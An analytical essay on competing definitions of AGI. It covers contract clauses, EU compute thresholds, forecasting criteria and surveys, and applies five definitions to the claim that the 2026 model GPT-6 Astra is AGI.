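Late in 2025 Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that the world hadn't changed much. The remark evidently had no effect on OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. In a joint statement on February 27, 2026, the two companies said that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, remained the same.

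Two months later the process was gone. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't contain the word AGI, but Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, took that phrase to mean that the clause had ended. Greg Brockman confirmed this in September, telling reporters that AGI was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a mission concept, according to Huxiu.

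Fixed dates are the easiest test to apply, because nobody can dispute when 2030 ends. But they no longer tie Microsoft's rights to the arrival of AGI, which was the purpose of the clause. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2027, by anyone's definition, Microsoft will keep its licence to the models for another five years.

### General-purpose models in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, as quoted in *General-purpose AI models* by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other products. The only standard of performance is "competently", which the definition doesn't tie to the level of a novice, a professional or anyone else.

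A company can't tell from the phrase "significant generality" whether the law applies to its model, so the European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 that set a numerical threshold. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the law normally applies to a model if its developer used more than 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations to train it and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The April draft set the threshold at a tenth of that, as the law firm Freshfields notes.

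A common rule of thumb for the computing used in training is

C = 6 × N × D

where:

- C is the number of operations.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model.
- D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model learns from.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Its training took roughly 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, three times the threshold. GPT-3 couldn't solve any of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, and hardly anyone would call it AGI, but it would count as a general-purpose model under these guidelines. A model with a billion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the same threshold.

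The threshold measures the computing used to train a model, which may not reflect how general the model is, so the Commission allows exceptions both ways. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) lists transcription, image upscaling, weather forecasting and gaming as specialised uses. A model that can do only one of these doesn't count as general-purpose, however much computing its developer used, while a sufficiently general model can count even if it falls below the threshold. The Commission preferred a single figure that companies can estimate to a list of tasks, which would presumably have needed constant revision.

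Estimates may be wrong by up to 30 percent, so a model that really took 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations could be estimated at 0.9 × 10<sup>23</sup>, below the threshold. The threshold helps determine whether a company must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, so an error has less serious consequences than if the threshold marked human-level intelligence. These duties are meant to inform the many businesses that build products on the model and to help copyright holders. For those purposes, how widely people can use a model matters far more than whether it is more intelligent than they are.

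Developers of models above a higher threshold have heavier duties, including testing for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents. Here the law compares models with other models, presuming that one trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations matches or exceeds the most advanced. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is less capable than presumed, but must carry out the duties in the meantime. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold.

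Computing power will become a worse guide over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less of it. The Commission therefore has to adjust the higher threshold when technology changes. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can rule authoritatively on what "significant generality" means.

### The Metaculus questions

Forecasters have to write their criteria before the event so that people can tell afterwards whose forecast was right. Metaculus is a website where people estimate when events will happen, and two of its best-known questions concern "weakly general" and "general" AI. A single system has to meet all four criteria in a column and be able to talk about what it is doing, so that developers can't qualify by bundling four separate programs together.

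| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversation** | Pass a typed Turing test of the kind set for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with expert-style questioning, images and audio |
| **Language and knowledge** | Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects |
| **Technical skill** | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after seeing fewer than ten past papers | Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
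| **Action** | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

These criteria are much more definite than OpenAI's contract, but some have become hard to apply. The Loebner contest last ran in 2019, so someone has to decide which other Turing test is close enough. The limit on past SAT papers was a sensible guard against contamination. But language models learn from huge amounts of internet text, where those papers are easy to find, so a model could get every question right and still not qualify.

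Because all four criteria are required, the date depends on whichever is met last. A forecaster who is confident about conversation, exams and programming may still give a late date because they expect the model car to take longer. Suppose each criterion has an 80 percent chance of being met by 2030. The chance that all four are met by then is 41 percent (0.8<sup>4</sup>) if they are independent, but 80 percent if the same advance would bring all of them at once.

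Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts for such questions have moved from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025, even where the criteria include robotics. No one can judge the accuracy of these forecasts until the questions resolve. Their report lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

Neither question covers everything people mean by AGI. A system could satisfy the harder one without being able to remember a colleague from one week to the next, an ability that Hendrycks and colleagues test. The early forecasts are for a particular list of achievements, and newspapers should describe them that way.

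### How wording changes a survey

Surveys show how much the choice of words can matter, even among similar experts. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about the future of their field. Some questions were about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others were about "full automation of labor", which is complete when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

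| | Median in the 2022 survey | Median in the 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |

In 2023 the median forecasts for when machines could do every task and when they could do every occupation were 69 years apart. It's hard to see how both could be right. An occupation is made up of tasks, or is itself one large task, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation at about the same time.

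Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. Some respondents may well have thought so, but in both cases the survey instructions were to consider what was feasible, not what people would adopt. So the 69 years can't simply be the time it takes employers to buy the machines.

More likely, the two questions brought different things to mind. Before answering about all occupations, respondents considered several particular ones, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about surgeons will probably give a later date than someone who has thought about "tasks", which may suggest benchmark items to an AI researcher. The form of the question moved estimates by ten to fifteen years, even though the definition stayed the same.

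Both medians moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, by 13 years for tasks and 48 years for occupations, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than either date. A median also doesn't show how unsure respondents were. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the 2023 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027.

These numbers are dated, since the researchers gave them before reasoning models existed, but according to Sarma and colleagues, theirs was still the latest large survey of experts in early 2026. By then, the central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on trends in computing power were in the 2030s, and some heads of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. Part of that spread comes from differing definitions. But Sarma and colleagues found that people who share a definition,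 an employer and the same data still reach very different conclusions, so better definitions would not make everyone agree.

### Choosing a trigger

Insurers learned from expensive disputes to write better conditions for payment. A catastrophe bond pays an insurer if a disaster such as a hurricane occurs, and Reuters describes a five-year legal fight over what one such bond covered after a storm in 2008. Payment on many bonds now depends on a measurement such as the wind speed at a particular place. This is less accurate, because a storm can flood a city without much wind, and the insurer then gets nothing. A computing threshold for AI can likewise miss what it is meant to detect.

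A contract can also avoid disputes by relying on expert judgment instead of a measurement. When one drug company buys another, it often promises an extra payment if the US Food and Drug Administration approves an experimental drug by a certain date. Approval takes a great deal of expert judgment, but it works as a trigger because neither company makes the decision and the agency had its procedures before they signed. OpenAI and Microsoft could have followed this model more closely by naming their panel and publishing its criteria in advance.

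*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes asking of any definition who wrote it, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may revise it. In the 2019 contract, OpenAI supplied the definition, stood to profit and did the certifying. The EU's arrangement does much better on these questions because, although developers estimate their own computing, the Commission can challenge their estimates and a court can overrule the Commission. It is also easier to set up, since nobody has to prove that a machine is as intelligent as a person.

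Using several thresholds reduces how much depends on any one of them. When OpenAI's revenue payments and Microsoft's exclusivity and research rights all depended on the word AGI, each company had a strong incentive to dispute its meaning. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments instead choose observable events that would make them reconsider particular plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. An official could accept that one of these events had happened without having an opinion on whether the AI was generally intelligent.

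A deadline also helps. In February 2026 Amazon committed to invest $35 billion in OpenAI, on top of an initial $15 billion, if OpenAI went public or reached a milestone that the companies kept secret. The obligation would have lapsed if neither had happened by the end of 2028, according to GeekWire. Some reporters guessed that the milestone was AGI, though Altman said that OpenAI was no longer making deals that stop when AGI arrives. Amazon had paid in full by August. Drecksler (2026), in *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment*, notes that Amazon didn't disclose in its filing which milestones released the money. Amazon was also free to invest early, so the payment isn't evidence that OpenAI had reached AGI or any other milestone.

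Even a clear criterion can fail if people reject the result. GPT-4.5 passed a short Turing test in 2025, and most people concluded that the test was too easy. This is a minor problem for forecasters. If Metaculus announces that a system has met all four criteria, those who predicted the right date will get their points even if everyone else is unimpressed. It is a bigger problem for contracts, because a party that loses billions of dollars on a technicality will go to court. The EU lets a developer present evidence against the presumption and then makes a decision, and the developer's duties continue in the meantime. OpenAI and Microsoft had far more money at stake and no definition that both trusted, so they agreed to use dates.

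## Judging the claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Within three days, OpenAI's president and the head of the company that made its chips had both said AGI was here.

### What Brockman and Huang said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch briefing that people would probably look back on this as about the time AGI was created, and that "it might be about this model". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that Brockman had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment but now thought it had come in bits and pieces.

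Brockman came closest to giving a criterion in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and said the real question was whether a system could learn from its users and adapt to their needs, however engineers built its memory. He didn't say how much learning would be enough. 卜 reports in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”* that Brockman also said the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI, a standard that depends on public opinion.

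The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman was using OpenAI's description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", but AGI Society found no definition in his remarks. Even if he meant that description, it does little to settle whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans it refers to, what the systems are smarter at, and what tools and memory they may use.

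OpenAI's launch announcement listed test results but didn't claim that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. When a reporter asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term and that OpenAI saw no harm in using it. Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

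Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. TechSpot points out that this was Huang's second such declaration of the year, and that he had based the first on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. His financial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make him wrong. But there was little to check, because he gave neither a definition of AGI nor a test for it.

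On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in an essay that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. His argument is compatible with Huang's post, although The Next Web contrasts the two, because a system can be too risky to scale up quickly whether or not it is AGI.

### How others answered

Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Marcus then referred to the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage.

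Forrester, a research and consulting firm, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had also signed the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues and several of his ten tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The timing doesn't support the accusation, since Marcus published the tasks ten months before the Hendrycks paper and almost two years before Astra. But Forrester is right that the standard is high. A system must pass at least eight of the ten tasks, and three of them call for prize-winning work, so it has to do at least one thing that hardly any person can do. A system could therefore fail the test and still match most people at nearly everything.

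Forrester's own verdict is that Astra is AGI, but barely competent. It judged Astra by three abilities it had listed in August 2025:

- **Building tools.** Forrester considers this achieved, because Astra wrote its own software while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games.
- **Learning by itself.** Astra barely qualifies, because what it learns is lost at the end of the session.
- **Collaborating.** This is the weakest, because models don't adapt to someone's preferences over months as a colleague does.

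Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria a year in advance. Its general definition requires a system to pursue goals across domains, but the first of its four stages only requires a system to act effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". A system that works in a single domain is close to what most people mean by narrow AI, so meeting the standard for that stage is weak evidence of generality.

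Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. If this testable prediction is right, Astra fails any definition that requires a machine to do everything nearly everyone can. Johnson also rejects the claim that Astra is AGI, arguing that no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But that argument implies that nobody can tell whether Astra is AGI, rather than that it isn't.

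Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark and does only what he could do himself, but faster. The second criticism is odd, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would be AGI by almost any definition based on performance. A lack of creativity would be a more serious shortcoming, and Astra's work in mathematics is some evidence about whether it is creative.

### What Astra did and what other models did

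On September 10, AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since Turing. For the Turing test and the Lovelace test of creativity, its table lists only "Prior GPT evidence", which comes from earlier OpenAI models.

A newer model might not pass the Turing test even if an older one did. GPT-4.5 passed only when it was given a persona to play, so its success depended on the instructions as well as the model. A later model might also be worse at pretending to be human if its developers trained it to be open about being an AI.

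Astra does have mathematical results of its own. For more than a decade, the best known result was that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced the 246 to 240. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra then helped reduce it to 186. It also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, which had stayed the same for more than 80 years. These results count against Goertzel's view, though the word "helped" leaves it unclear how many of the ideas came from people.

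OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem within days of Huang's post, but this is much weaker evidence about Astra because a different OpenAI model found the proof.

Astra's test scores vary a lot. It got nearly full marks on the hardest level of FrontierMath and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, but only 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work. That was still more than twice the 18.1 percent scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best model.

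On two broad measures, Astra wasn't the best model at the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with Astra's 57.2 percent, and 65.7 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with Astra's 61.2. Anyone who calls Astra the first AGI therefore needs to explain why Fable 5.1 didn't qualify. Brockman hinted at an answer when he stressed Astra's computer use, which lets it operate software through the screen as a person would, without a special connector for each program. That greatly widens the range of things a model can do, but a further argument is needed to show that it marks the line between AGI and everything before it.

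### Five definitions applied to Astra

The table applies five definitions to Astra as OpenAI released it in September. "Untested" means that the available evidence doesn't settle the question.

| Definition | What it requires | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI in Searle's sense | A mind that really understands, just because it runs the right program | None, since good answers don't prove understanding in Searle's sense | Untested |
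| Efficient learning | Acquiring any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can | Fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in simple video games | Untested outside those games |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | Full marks in all ten | Excellent mathematics, but no set of ten scores in the launch results | Untested |
| Google DeepMind's levels | For Emerging AGI, at least equalling an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. For Competent AGI, matching the median skilled adult at most of them | Strong results on many tests, but few comparisons with skilled adults | Emerging: met. Competent: untested |
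| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work, with a high degree of autonomy | Work at least as good as a professional's on 20.8% of freelance projects, and no body for manual work | Not met |

Searle's row would stay the same even if Astra got full marks on every test, because the Chinese room also gives perfect answers. Brockman and Huang were evidently talking about what Astra can do, so this row doesn't count against them.

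The requirement in the second row is ARC Prize's definition of AGI. Astra's results are strong evidence for one kind of skill, but the definition covers every skill a person can acquire. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that the evidence for AGI was not there yet.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, has a different objection. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would read far less than people do and still learn and reason much better. This is a higher standard than ARC Prize's, which only requires a machine to learn as efficiently as people. But he is right that a model's training text matters, since nobody knows how much it helped Astra with the games.

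Whether Astra could meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition probably depends on how graders treat its notes. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can keep notes during a long job and search earlier parts of the record. Brockman told Stratechery that written notes had worked unreasonably well, and that whether a model stored its memories in notes or in its network was a detail. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the use of notes a "capability contortion" that hides a lack of long-term memory.

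Brockman's view is reasonable for facts. If an assistant needs to know that a client's deadline is Friday, a note works as well as a memory. Notes work less well for skills that people find hard to put into words, such as telling from a client's tone that a joke has gone too far. Because the definition requires full marks in everything, failing to store such skills would by itself change the verdict to "not met".

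Brockman's claim is strongest under Google DeepMind's levels of AGI. If Emerging AGI counts as AGI, Astra is AGI, but so were the chatbots of 2023. Competent AGI is harder to judge because most of Astra's scores are percentages of correct answers, with no comparison to skilled adults. Its 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, for example, would be well above the median professional's score if that were 30 percent, but far below it if it were 90. Astra may well be Competent at a large share of cognitive tasks, but finding out whether that share amounts to "most" would require choosing the tasks and testing people on them.

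Astra most clearly fails the charter's definition of AGI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that OpenAI left one of its own benchmarks of economic work out of the launch, and GDPval doesn't appear in the published results. The omission proves little, since Astra might do well on it. Astra's score of 20.8 percent on the Remote Labor Index is better evidence, since a second freelancer would probably score much higher. The charter also counts manual work, which Astra can't do.

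Newer models don't change these verdicts. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have higher scores on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, but doing better at the same games doesn't show that a model can learn other things. Fable 5.2 did about twice as well as Astra on the Remote Labor Index. If models keep improving at this rate, one of them may soon outperform people at most freelance computer work. To meet the charter's definition, it would also have to outperform people at jobs like nursing and plumbing. Even that wouldn't show that Huang was right about a different model in September.

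### Earlier claims that AGI had arrived

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a study of an early version of GPT-4. They used a 1994 statement signed by 52 researchers, which describes intelligence as including reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. They invented tasks for the model, such as writing a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes and drawing a unicorn in a language meant for technical diagrams. They concluded that one could reasonably see GPT-4 as an early but incomplete version of AGI, but acknowledged that it was bad at planning and didn't learn from experience.

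Critics objected that outsiders couldn't repeat the experiments without access to that version of the model, and couldn't tell how new the tasks were without knowing what was in its training data. These are good objections to the evidence, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes that people largely agreed about what the model had done and disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

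Later in 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig went further and wrote that AGI was already here. They compared the language models of the time with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that people now recognise as general-purpose, although it was extremely slow by modern standards. The comparison is a good argument that a system can be general before it is powerful, but it gives no reason to think that the models had reached human level, which many definitions also require.

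Agüera y Arcas told Musser that learning to predict the next word is special because it requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Musser points out that this isn't true of people, since some who lose language through brain damage can still play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models don't have separate parts for language and reasoning, so people can ask them to do an open-ended range of things.

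He is right that the range of requests is open-ended. But how general a model is depends on how many of those requests it can carry out, and GPT-4 couldn't solve many puzzles that most people find easy. His view is also awkward for Brockman, because if AGI arrived by 2023, Astra can't have been the first.

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* in early 2026 that AI already has human-level intelligence. They hold that a general intelligence needn't be perfect or know everything, since no person meets that standard. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the essay relies too heavily on tests and weakens the original meaning of AGI.

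The reply's best argument is that a machine can give the same answers as people for different reasons. In one experiment, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models still gave confident ratings. This is a difference in ability, because someone who relies on a source needs to know how far to trust it. Better tests could detect the problem, for example by scoring a model's confidence as well as its answers.

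Some of the other arguments are weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. This forecast depends on how many companies use AI as well as on what AI can do. They also describe economic definitions of AGI as a recent departure from the original idea, but Mark Gubrud defined AGI partly by its use in industrial operations when he first used the term in 1997.

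Later results have made part of their argument out of date. They wrote that models struggle with long chains of reasoning, and that some of the mathematical problems AI had solved were unsolved only because they were obscure. The Navier–Stokes problem, however, is well known. Their point about dependence on people has held up better, since systems still fail at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

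### What the conflicting verdicts mean

The five verdicts on Astra differ partly because evidence is missing. Researchers could fill two of the gaps in the table by giving Astra the Hendrycks test and publishing the ten scores, and by comparing the model with skilled adults on a wide range of tasks.

More evidence wouldn't show which row to use. Suppose Astra got full marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities but still couldn't do most paid work. Someone who cares about the range of a mind's abilities could call it AGI, someone who cares about jobs could say it isn't, and neither would be wrong about Astra. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* says that Google DeepMind's levels, the ten abilities and Chollet's measure of learning are three different quantities, not three estimates of one.

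The same paper draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept, such as "art" or "democracy". People who use these words competently can disagree indefinitely about what they mean, because the words express approval as well as describe. Calling a painting art usually praises it, and calling a model AGI makes it sound historic. The paper therefore predicts that better evidence alone won't end the dispute.

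The claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks was tested against five kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the definition based on task performance supported the claim. The definitions based on levels, ten abilities and efficient learning did not, and there was too little evidence to judge the claim by the economic definition.

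Two of those results now look different. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are far better evidence of efficient learning than any available in 2025. Tests on freelance projects have also changed the verdict under the economic definition from undecided to negative, at least for Astra. So evidence can do much to settle whether a system meets a chosen definition of AGI, even if it can't settle which definition to choose.

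### Whether to drop the term

Some researchers think the choice isn't worth making. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as their "north-star goal". One reason they give is that the word creates an illusion of consensus, since people who say they are working towards AGI may want different things. Another is that aiming for generality lets developers postpone deciding what a system is for. They recommend more specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. For example, a hospital could aim to halve the time its nurses spend on paperwork, and could tell whether it had succeeded.

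In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024), Melanie Mitchell questions the idea of AGI. Mitchell writes that AI researchers commonly see intelligence as a general ability to achieve goals, while many who study people and animals see it as a collection of abilities shaped by a particular body and way of life. If the second view is right, there may be no single scale on which a machine could reach the human level. This is a good reason to distrust a single score for AGI, but it doesn't rule out definitions that use several scores, such as the one by Hendrycks and colleagues.

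Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that declaring AGI wouldn't help businesses, governments or safety researchers decide what to do. They think AI's effects depend on how people adopt it, which can take decades, whereas the first atomic bomb test was an unmistakable explosion with obvious military importance. The computer scientist Ben Recht made a similar point about current models in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*: "I don't think it matters whether or not they're artificially generally intelligent."

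Astra's release supports this argument because a specific finding about what Astra could do changed how OpenAI released it, while the AGI label seems to have had very little effect. Before the launch, OpenAI determined that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step help from a person. This is the "critical" threshold in its safety policy. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests and limited the strongest abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Brockman's remarks about AGI had no comparable consequence, and *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that investors didn't care about Huang's announcement either.

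But the argument works only against vague declarations of AGI. If someone showed that a machine could do every job in a hospital for less than the staff cost, hospital managers and governments would have a lot to plan for, even if the change took twenty years. A precise and demanding definition of AGI could therefore identify a development that people should act on, but the claims about Astra didn't use one.

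Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, defends the term "AGI" by comparing it to a vague region. He argues that we can still tell which direction such a region lies in, and that it only looks vague from close by. A driver in Edinburgh can head for London without knowing exactly where London begins, and whether Watford counts as part of London matters only once the driver has almost arrived. In 2007, when Goertzel and Pennachin published their book on AGI, nobody needed an exact definition to see that a program that could translate, write code and explain a joke would be closer to AGI than Deep Blue was.

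This defence requires that progress towards one definition of AGI generally be progress towards the others. So far this has largely been true. Models that improve on one test usually improve on others, and GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities tested by Hendrycks and colleagues. But both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, and robots have improved much more slowly than chatbots. A laboratory that wanted to meet OpenAI's charter would now have to spend a lot of its money on robots, while one that wanted full marks for the ten abilities could ignore robots and work on memory.

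Irving, in defending the term "AGI", also concedes that it is vague when applied to systems close to AGI, as Astra is. The term is still useful for explaining to a student in broad terms what a research field is trying to build, and for distinguishing Astra from a chess program. But nobody can use it to judge whether Astra is AGI without first saying which definition they mean.
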